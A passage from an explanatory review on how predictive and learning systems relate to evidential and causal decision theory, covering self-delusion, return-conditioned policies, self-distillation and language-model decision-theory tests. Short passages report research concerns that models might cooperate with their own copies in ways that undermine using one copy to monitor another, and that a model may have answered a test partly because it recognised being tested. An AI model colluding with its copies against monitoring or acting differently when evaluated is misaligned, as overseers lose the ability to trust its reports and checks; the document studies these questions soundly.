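Oesterheld and colleagues' agents learn how good their choices are by making them. A language model instead learns to predict text that people wrote, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its developers then use the predictions as actions. The model writes what it predicts a capable person would write next. Programs that control robots or play games can work the same way, predicting recorded movements or moves instead of words.

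Even a model that predicts perfectly can act badly. People act on what they know, so their actions are evidence of those facts to an observer. When a model takes the same action without having that information, the action is no longer evidence of the facts, but the model may still treat it as if an informed expert had chosen it. This mistake can affect both how the model interprets its past actions and how it plans new ones.

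### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the mistake about past actions a self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

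The model learns that the expert opens box 1 half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Both predictions are correct. But now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, applies the second prediction to its own choice, and becomes certain that it will find the prize:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

It would have been just as certain about box 2. The 1 and the 0 in this formula are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is there and when it is not. The model's own chance of opening box 1 is ½ in both cases, and with that figure the calculation gives

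(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

This is what treating the act as an intervention achieves. The model can still learn from what it finds inside.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that this arm is better than any given rival by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Winning nothing then divides those odds by 3, so the model's odds on a bad arm double every time it pulls that arm and loses. In one run of 20 rounds, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. Only one of three such runs settled on the best arm, compared with all three when the model treated its pulls as interventions.

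*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model could treat its own guess as evidence in a conversation. The model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model continues as if its guess were correct. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, the model would learn about hidden facts from the user's words but not from its own. The rule makes little difference if the user's words already show who the author is.

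A trained network can't simply apply this rule, because it has only learned to continue sequences, and working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and its act is added to the record. An expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done, and training makes the model more likely to choose that act. Because the model chose the acts in the record without knowing the hidden fact, it learns that they reveal nothing about it. Recordings of the expert are not enough for this training, because once the model does something the expert didn't do, nobody knows how the recording would have continued.

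### When one's own past act is still evidence

An agent can ignore its past act as evidence about the world only if it still knows everything that influenced the act. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an agent learns which one on 80% of occasions and guesses on the rest. It writes down a box number and then loses its memory. When it reads the note, it should be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% confident that the prize is in that box. If it treated the note as an intervention, it would throw away this information. If it still had its memory, the note would add no evidence about the prize's location beyond what it remembered.

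Some language models are in a similar position. They reason at length before each answer, but the software deletes this reasoning before the next turn. The earlier answer is then the only trace of that reasoning, so the model has good reason to give it some weight.

Past acts can also be evidence about the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues' agents infer their own policy from what they do. Likewise, a model that sees it has just deleted a file without asking gains evidence about how it and its copies behave. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a similar process within a single text, where each token a model samples adds some information about the speaker. After three rude sentences, it is reasonable to predict a rude fourth. That prediction is not a reason to write one, but a model that acts on its predictions will write it anyway.

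### How language models treat their own answers

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The same model had produced the first answer from the same question, with some randomness added, so seeing it gave the model no new information about the city.

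When the model could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. When it couldn't see its answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. In other conditions, Kumaran and colleagues added advice that supposedly came from another model. Across all conditions, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also stuck to answers they could see.

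When Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer about three times in four, so it was not simply copying. We would expect the rise in confidence from a model that treats its own guess as an informed person's statement. But the result doesn't prove this is the cause, since people also tend to stand by what they have said, and the model could have learned this habit from their writing.

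In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that a model's earlier mistakes can make it more likely to make new ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of a long conversation, they made up histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

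A predictor has some reason to respond like this, because a record full of mistakes probably comes from someone who is bad at arithmetic and will make more. In this experiment the model had not made the errors itself, so they were not evidence of its ability. If it had made them, they would have been a reason to predict more errors, but the correct total would not have changed.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports behaviour closer to the slot-machine runs. Models with about 2 billion parameters tended to copy the most frequent action in the record, regardless of what it had earned. Models with 27 billion parameters mostly did not, although they still explored too little. Larger models may therefore avoid plain copying but still be sensitive to errors in their history.

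### Learning from a teacher who has seen the answer

Developers now often train language models by self-distillation, which resembles counterfactual teaching. A "student" model answers a question. A "teacher", usually the same model with the correct solution or some other help in its input, then assigns probabilities to each word of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student trains on its own answers, so it need not treat them as an expert's. But it may still learn to behave as if it had seen the solution.

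In some cases the student learns nothing. *PAST* (2026) describes a task in which the student writes a string of 0s and 1s and succeeds only if they are all the same. If it chooses ten digits at random, its chance of success is 2 in 1,024. The teacher knows in advance what the student's last digit will be and repeats that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. But the student sees only the digits it has already written, and given those, the teacher's next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses each digit with those odds, so the training doesn't change it.

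A student that imitated the teacher's finished strings would do better. It would write a random first digit, treat it as evidence of what the teacher knew, and repeat it to the end. Its inference about the hidden digit would be a delusion, but it would succeed every time because the task only requires its digits to match each other. In the game with the prize and the frog, success depends on the hidden fact, so treating its own action as evidence would not help.

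*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under one common training measure, the student can do no better than match the average of what the teacher would do across everything the teacher might have seen. The error that always remains equals the information that the teacher's choices carry about the hidden help, which is one bit per digit in the string task.

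The student's reports about itself are a harder case. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence after each answer. A teacher that has seen the solution is nearly always confident, and rightly so. A student that copies this confidence becomes sure of answers it had to work out without the solution. On science questions, one form of self-distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 31% to 49%, while its average confidence rose from 90% to 97%.

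To reduce this overconfidence, Zhang and colleagues keep the teacher's guidance on the answer but replace its confidence with the student's own success rate. If the student gets a question right in three of eight attempts, for example, it is trained to report 37.5% confidence. With another form of self-distillation, this reduced the model's average confidence from 94% to 77%, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. With the first form, it overcorrected: confidence fell to 38%, below the accuracy of about 50%. The hidden solution can't be the only cause of the overconfidence, however, since the model's confidence was already 59 points above its accuracy before this training.

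*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that the same hidden information can harm models that reason at length but help models that only follow instructions. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) proposes simultaneously training one model to use the extra information and to act without it.

### Planning by assuming success

A predictive model can also produce plans. The user supposes that things have gone well and asks the model what the agent probably did. Suppose that a safe act always returns 0.9, while a gamble returns 1 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the recordings contain 1,000 attempts at each, 100 of them returned 1, and all of those were gambles. Hence

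P(gamble | return of 1) = 1,

and a model that acts on this prediction always gambles. It expects a return of 1 and gets 0.1 on average.

This resembles the error about past actions. Among the attempts that returned 1, the gamblers look like people who knew they would win. A model that imitates them makes the same choice without that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call this way of planning towards a goal another form of delusion, because supposing that the goal has been reached gives the model false information about hidden facts.

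The planner goes wrong because it predicts the act from an assumed return, instead of predicting the return from each possible act. This error doesn't come from EDT. Under both EDT and CDT, the safe act is worth 0.9 and the gamble 0.1, so an agent following either theory plays safe.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains control as inference, a well-known approach that uses this kind of reasoning. For each step, the model includes a variable that records whether the step was "optimal", and the probability that it was rises exponentially with the reward. The planner assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions were taken. If each action has a predictable result, this favours the plans with the highest total reward. But if the results depend partly on luck, the planner also infers that the luck was good.

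In the example, let *k* be a scale factor that multiplies all the rewards. If both acts are equally likely beforehand, supposing optimality gives them the weights

gamble: 0.1 × e^k + 0.9

safe act: e^(0.9k).

Raising *k* is meant to make the planner care more about reward and choose less randomly. Here it eventually makes the gamble almost certain:

| *k* | Planner's chance of gambling | Its assumed chance of winning the gamble | Chance of gambling after the repair |
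|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 31% |
| 10 | 21% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 94% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The gamble becomes the more likely choice once *k* exceeds about 23. Levine explains that the planner in effect assumes it can influence chance events, with a penalty that depends on how much it changes their probabilities. Large enough rewards outweigh that penalty.

The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that the probabilities of what follows each act keep their true values and only the choice of act varies. The gamble then counts for its average reward, 0.1*k*, and the safe act for 0.9*k*. This has the same effect as an intervention in the game with the boxes, because in both cases the model can no longer change the probability it assigns to something the agent doesn't control.

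### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recordings to predict an agent's next action given the total reward the agent went on to collect. To use it, one specifies a high reward and carries out the actions it predicts. This is called a return-conditioned policy, and it worked well on the usual test games, in which chance plays little part.

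Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that such a policy can fail however much data it has. In their example, one act always returns 1. A second returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and a third never returns exactly 1. If the recordings contain all three equally often, a third of the attempts that returned 1 came from the second act. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that act a third of the time, and averages

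⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

They also proved that a return-conditioned policy with unlimited data reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that someone reached the goal, in addition to knowing what they did, gives no further information about how chance events turned out. Total reward usually doesn't meet this condition, but the average reward of everyone who behaved the same way does.

Their method, ESPER, first sorts the recordings into groups by behaviour, penalising any grouping that helps predict chance events. It then labels each recording with its group's average reward and trains a policy to act according to that label. In the opening example, the safe attempts would get the label 0.9 and the gambles 0.1, so no recording would carry the label 1. A user who asked for 0.9 would get the safe act.

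Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Value-based method | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

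*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that researchers proved in 2022 that return-conditioned learning finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including almost no randomness. A related method, imitating successful attempts, is still common in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a predictor into an assistant, according to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026).

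The harm from keeping only successful attempts depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model tries a safe act and a gamble equally often, and the safe act passes a test 90% of the time and the gamble 10%. If developers keep every attempt that passes, safe acts will outnumber gambles by nine to one. But if they keep only top-scoring attempts, and only a lucky gamble can get a top score, every attempt they keep will be a gamble.

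### Training a model on its own actions

Planning by assuming success can also make a model too cautious. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. There are eight equally likely sequences. The one with three diamonds contributes one win, and the four that start with a heart contribute two on average, so

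P(diamond first | win) = 1/3.

The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. If it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win, because winners who started with a diamond could only have continued that way. It usually avoids the diamond because most of the players it learned from would have made a mistake afterwards, like the chess player who won't sacrifice her queen because bad players mishandle the moves that follow.

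Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own successful games removes this error. After one round of retraining, it starts with a diamond half the time, then two thirds, then four fifths, and so on towards certainty. They prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy if every result is either a success or a failure and the model initially gives every action some chance. The proof does not cover the gamble with a return of 1. If only a return of 1 counts as success, the only games kept for retraining, in the first round and every later one, are those where the model gambled.

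Retraining can also remove false beliefs about past actions. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had fixed correct positions, but those of the other five varied from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once an expert had set those five, and it made the same prediction after its own guesses. They then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predicted chance that the lock will open with the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock in about 17% of games, up from 16%, but it was less confident that it had succeeded.

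The training data must include outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up on the web and a later model learns from it, the training will only confirm the delusions, because a confident guess about an author looks the same whether or not it was right. The result also depends on how much of the data is the model's own. Suppose a share *m* of the recordings with the two boxes comes from the model's random guesses and the rest from the expert, and the model can't tell them apart. It will then expect the prize with probability 1 − *m*/2. If half the recordings are its own, it will still be 75% confident when it should be 50%.

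Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, rewarding the ones that succeed. Evidence is mixed on whether this cures the errors. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained this way to reason before answering were unaffected by mistakes in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But these models also work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, which might explain the result, since Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history helps ordinary models too. And o1-preview, which also reasons before answering, favoured its own visible answers in Kumaran and colleagues' tests. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models can keep a written counter accurate where Sinha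 and colleagues' running total fails, because each step of the counter only adds 1. The effect of past errors may therefore depend on how hard each step is. All these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Robots that foresee only success

Recent work on robots measures undue optimism more clearly. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen after a given action, often as a video, so that a robot can compare actions before it moves. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but a world model given the same movements produced a video of a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training on mostly successful attempts. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a robot's grip failed, existing world models predicted the result hardly better than a program that assumes nothing moves.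 However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports a model that produced realistic failures even though its final training used only successful demonstrations.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models Dream of Success* why successful recordings can teach a model so little about failure. If the data contain only one action for each starting situation, a model can predict every result correctly without learning what another action would have done. They therefore altered the movements in successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions. Training on the results reduced the share of failing actions that the model rated as likely successes from 80% to an average of 38% in one set of simulated tasks. With a real robot arm, the share of failures for which the model's predicted video looked more like success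 fell from 90% to 33%.

A model that expects everything to fail will never rate a failure as a likely success, so a lower rate of that error isn't always an improvement. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated about 99% of successes as likely failures. Better predictions also didn't make the robots more capable. Across four sets of simulated tasks, they succeeded about 97% of the time with or without the new training.

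Xu and colleagues also compared the altered demonstrations with failures produced by the robot's own policy, using the same number of failures for each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher after training on the robot's own failures. This is probably because the robot's own failures tend to come from situations that were already going badly, so the model can learn to recognise the situation and ignore the action. Altering a demonstration changes the action but keeps the situation the same.

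## What do trained systems do in such problems?

Developers rarely choose a decision theory for a robot or a language model. They choose a training method, and any leaning towards EDT or CDT comes from the rewards and the text the system learns from. For some methods, researchers can prove which choices the training will favour. With a finished language model, they have to ask it about decision problems or observe how it acts in them, and its answers may not match its actions.

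### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, starts with a driverless car. Suppose that each morning the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better in the records. But if a whole fleet drives carefully every day, other drivers learn that these cars always give way, so they cut in front, as drivers already do with timid driverless cars. Trips then get much longer, and some of the safety gain disappears.

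In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on the agent's situation and its action. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, the outcome also depends directly on the agent's policy, including the probability with which it takes each action. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who knows these probabilities but can't foresee the result of any particular random draw. If *p* is the agent's probability of taking one box, then

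value of one box = 10*p*

value of both boxes = 10*p* + 5

average reward = *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But the learners that Bell and colleagues study estimate the value of each action and increasingly take the one with the higher estimate. Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one at every value of *p*, so a learner that keeps trying each action can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5.

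Bell and colleagues prove that certain learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all best given that the agent follows it. The result applies to any learner that takes the best-looking action more and more reliably and whose estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if they keep trying every action, adjust their estimates at a suitable rate, and face rewards that change smoothly with the policy.

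The loss can be large. In another of their examples, action A always pays 1 more than action B, but both lose 100(*p* − ½)², where *p* is now the probability of A. Choosing A 50.5% of the time earns about 0.5 per round. The only ratifiable policy is to always choose A, which earns 1 − 25 = −24 per round.

These learners resemble causal decision theorists, but only because the predictor can't foresee their random acts. If it predicted each act with a fixed accuracy, random or not, one-boxing would pay more on average, and the same learner would come to prefer it. Bell and colleagues think their version of the problem is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can often work out its probabilities without knowing how each random draw will turn out.

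A learner that stops experimenting can also end up taking one box. The theorem then requires only that the actions it still takes be equally good, which is automatically true if it always takes the same action.

### When learning never settles

Every problem whose rewards change smoothly with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. If Death knows the traveller's probabilities and the journey to Aleppo is free, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that explores as Kim and Lee's agents do, with only an occasional random action, always gives one city a much higher probability than the other, so it can't settle on that policy.

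A "softmax" learner gives higher probabilities to actions it estimates to be better, so it can learn to choose randomly between them. Bell and colleagues tested one on a lopsided version of the problem, in which the traveller still gets 5 if Death is waiting in Aleppo. The ratifiable policy is to flee to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which gives each city an expected payoff of about 6.7. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy as long as the randomness in its choices faded slowly enough.

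Slow fading doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mix, but learning pushes the agent away from that mix whenever it gets close. They proved that a softmax learner will almost surely never settle. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a gain of 1 for winning and a loss of 10 for losing, against an opponent who plays with the learner's own probabilities. The learners kept moving between rock, paper and scissors. Among learners that nearly always took the best-looking action, even the overall share of each move kept swinging, and each swing took longer than the last. Anyone who tested such a system during one long phase could mistake it for permanent behaviour.

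Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to be only partly like this, since most of what happens around a car depends on what it does, not on its policy. They also did not study methods that adjust a policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action, and leave these for later work. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

### Training against one's own copies

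*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Moonshot's language model Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas. The model answers the same dilemma several times, and each answer's score is the average number of points its move would earn against the moves in the other answers. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

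Suppose six of eight answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer is paired with five other cooperators and two defectors and averages (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43. Each defecting answer is paired with six cooperators and one defector and averages 12/7, or about 1.71. Training strengthens the answers with higher scores, so it favours defection, even though eight cooperators would average 1 point each and eight defectors would average 0. The scoring compares one answer with another while holding the rest of the group fixed, which is how a causal decision theorist compares acts. Kimi came to favour CDT more, as the title reports.

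Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cites a more general argument by Mallen. Many reinforcement learning methods select actions that *cause* high reward, so reward-seeking models may come to follow CDT. The arithmetic above supports this for training in which the model's copies act separately. It wouldn't apply if training scored each answer against an exact copy of itself, because cooperating would then always earn 1 and defecting 0.

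### When an overseer gives the reward

In many kinds of training, a person or another program looks at what the agent did and assigns a score. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent that wants only a high score from such an overseer. The overseer tries to make the score equal to the expected utility of what the agent has done. There are two ways to calculate it:

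E[utility | act, observations]

E[utility | do(act), observations].

The overseer can follow evidential or causal decision theory when scoring, and the agent can follow either when choosing how to get a high score. Oesterheld shows that what the overseer observes determines whether the agent's choices follow the overseer's theory or the agent's own.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. If the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with, the score is that amount under both formulas. The agent then tries to maximise the money according to its own decision theory, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

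Suppose the money goes straight into an investment that the overseer never sees, so the score depends only on the choice. An overseer who uses EDT scores taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because doing so causes a higher score. An overseer who uses CDT always scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, so even an evidential agent will take both.

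| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | If the overseer sees the money | If the overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | both boxes | one box |
| CDT | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |

A causalist overseer therefore has to choose between reporting her honest estimate and rewarding the act she thinks is right. Once the agent has taken both boxes, the overseer agrees that the opaque box is probably empty, so her most accurate score is the evidential one. But giving that score rewards one-boxing, which she considers a mistake.

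Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have the overseer assign the score before anyone observes the results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the results, the designers need to ensure that the agent and the overseer follow the same theory. The analysis covers a single choice by an agent that already understands its situation, and leaves out the purely logical connection between two copies of a program.

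It also suggests a reason to be cautious about language models' answers. When a grader scores a model's written answer to a question about Newcomb's problem, the grader has no payout to observe. This training would teach the model to give the answer the grader approves of, regardless of what the model would choose if it faced real boxes.

### What language models say

The strongest language models can now identify what each theory recommends almost without error. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions on this in DTBench, a benchmark that grew out of a dataset Oesterheld and others published in 2024. The questions concern situations in which someone accurately predicts an agent's behaviour or the agent deals with copies or near-copies of itself.

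DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test competence and have a correct answer, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. The research group Epoch AI notes that random guessing would score 40% and that a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. These have no agreed answers, so researchers record how often the model's answers agree with EDT.

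The 2024 study found that models with higher competence scores also gave more evidential answers. Anthropic found the same with its newer models, and also found that both scores rose when a model could use more computation on each question. These results might mean that better reasoning leads to evidential conclusions. But the two scores rise together almost exactly among Anthropic's models and much more loosely among OpenAI's, so differences in training probably matter too.

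*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in which the leading models all took one box, smoked in the smoking lesion case and gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. One explanation it offers is that these views are common among people who write about decision theory online. If so, the models' agreement adds little support for the views, because the models learned from much of the same text.

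The models' attitudes may also be closer to functional decision theory (FDT) than to EDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

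One of these 12 was XOR blackmail, in which a perfect predictor knows whether a scandal is about to cost the agent $150 million. The predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay, and otherwise sends nothing. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 1%. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million 99% of the time and $150 million 1% of the time, or $100.5 million on average. An agent that refuses loses only $1.5 million on average, so FDT recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

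Mythos 5 refused, but it also wrote in its reasoning that the problem came from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, that they argue for refusing, and that refusing was the expected answer. Anthropic grants that the model may have refused partly because it was aware of being tested. The transcript shows that the model is familiar with the literature, but is weak evidence of what it would do if it received a real letter.

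In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on another Claude model, members of the DTBench team say that EDT and FDT almost always agree on these questions, so the scores fit a trend towards either theory. They included few cases like the smoking lesion because evidentialists dispute what EDT recommends there. Some attitude questions also test other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a committed evidentialist could easily give it too.

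Opus 4.7 doesn't follow FDT consistently either. Excluding questions like that one, it didn't fully side with EDT on 17 questions, and the team judged that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them. In one of the 13, a disguised smoking lesion problem, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. When asked directly whether it endorses EDT, it says it doesn't. Its general statements, its answers about particular cases and its conduct could therefore all be inconsistent with one another.

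### What they do when the other player is similar

Anthropic is interested in these tests because models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating. This could make it harder for a company to use one copy to monitor another.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing conduct in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma instead of asking their opinions about what move to make. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten choices at each level. The points had no value outside the game, however.

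When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model defected essentially every time except GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that chose more or less at random throughout. When they did mention it, the models behaved very differently:

- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
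- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even at 100%. It tended to reason that it couldn't influence a separate player.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but less at higher levels and never at 100%.

Many of the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. Most often they assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector), cooperation is then better above 50%, the same threshold as for their agents. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move to theirs. If *b* is the similarity, cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting *b* + 3(1 − *b*), so cooperation is better only above 75%. Models that reason evidentially can therefore still have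 different thresholds for cooperating.

Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the players gave in writing. It found self-interest in every condition but rarely found concern for joint welfare. The argument that similar players will reason alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The players seem to have cooperated because they thought it would benefit them, at least if their written reasoning reflects how they chose.

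But the models were poor judges of whether the score was evidence at all. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire or a very hard academic exam. This made little difference to how much most of them cooperated, but Claude now cooperated more as the score rose and no longer stopped near 100%.

In some trials, the score was said to come from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveals nothing about how anyone plays. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma, an open model from Google, usually identified the score as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. In the earlier trials, three models sometimes cooperated after being told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

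An evidential decision theorist would ignore the coin tosses, because her choice is no evidence about what another player will do just because their tosses came out similarly. The models' cooperation therefore can't all come from sound evidential reasoning. Some of it looks like a response to the word "similarity", and several models cooperated less when the instructions described the same comparison in terms of differences. Anyone able to give a model a made-up score could exploit this.

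### Do models know what they will do?

To judge whether another player will act as it does, a model needs some idea of how it will act itself. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on records of the first one's answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. It also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers changed its behaviour. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky economic choices described themselves as fond of risk, although nothing in the training examples described them that way.

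These results matter for the tickle defence, which requires an agent to know what drives its choice. A model that can predict itself well in simple cases might have that knowledge there, and would then learn little more about its copies from its act. In longer, more complicated tasks, it would still learn something from what it did.

A model can't always assume that its copies agree with it either. In another of Cooper and colleagues' benchmarks, one copy of a model estimates the probability of a claim, and another copy estimates the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The second estimate should never be higher than the first, but sometimes it is. Even the highest-scoring models are well short of full consistency on questions like this.

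Kundu and colleagues also tested models' self-knowledge. They showed a model another model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions, but not its own answers, and asked how similar the two models were. The judges nearly always reported high similarity, even on the academic exam, where the models' actual answers seldom agreed. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. Judges gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers. Perhaps a model takes a well-argued answer to be one it would have given.

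Kundu and colleagues then had the models play using these scores. Each player would get 2 points if both always cooperated and 1 point if both always defected:

| Basis of the similarity score | Average points, using measured similarity | Average points, using the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
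| Academic exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam, the models did better by overestimating their similarity. The measured similarity scores were so low that models using them nearly always defected, while models using their own ratings cooperated much of the time. Overestimating helped because both players tended to do it. A model with a more accurate picture of its own answers could have detected how little the two agreed, defected, and earned 3 points against a partner that cooperated because it still overestimated their similarity.

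## What should a system predict when its prediction changes the outcome?

Kundu and colleagues' models did better when they overestimated their similarity, because the estimates changed how both players acted. Published forecasts can change events in the same way. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor keeps its forecast secret, and the agent's act is only evidence about it. A published forecast, however, is an act that helps cause the event it describes. Under both EDT and CDT, a forecaster who wants a good score should therefore take this effect into account, but doing so can make the forecasts less accurate.

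### Forecasts that stay true once people have read them

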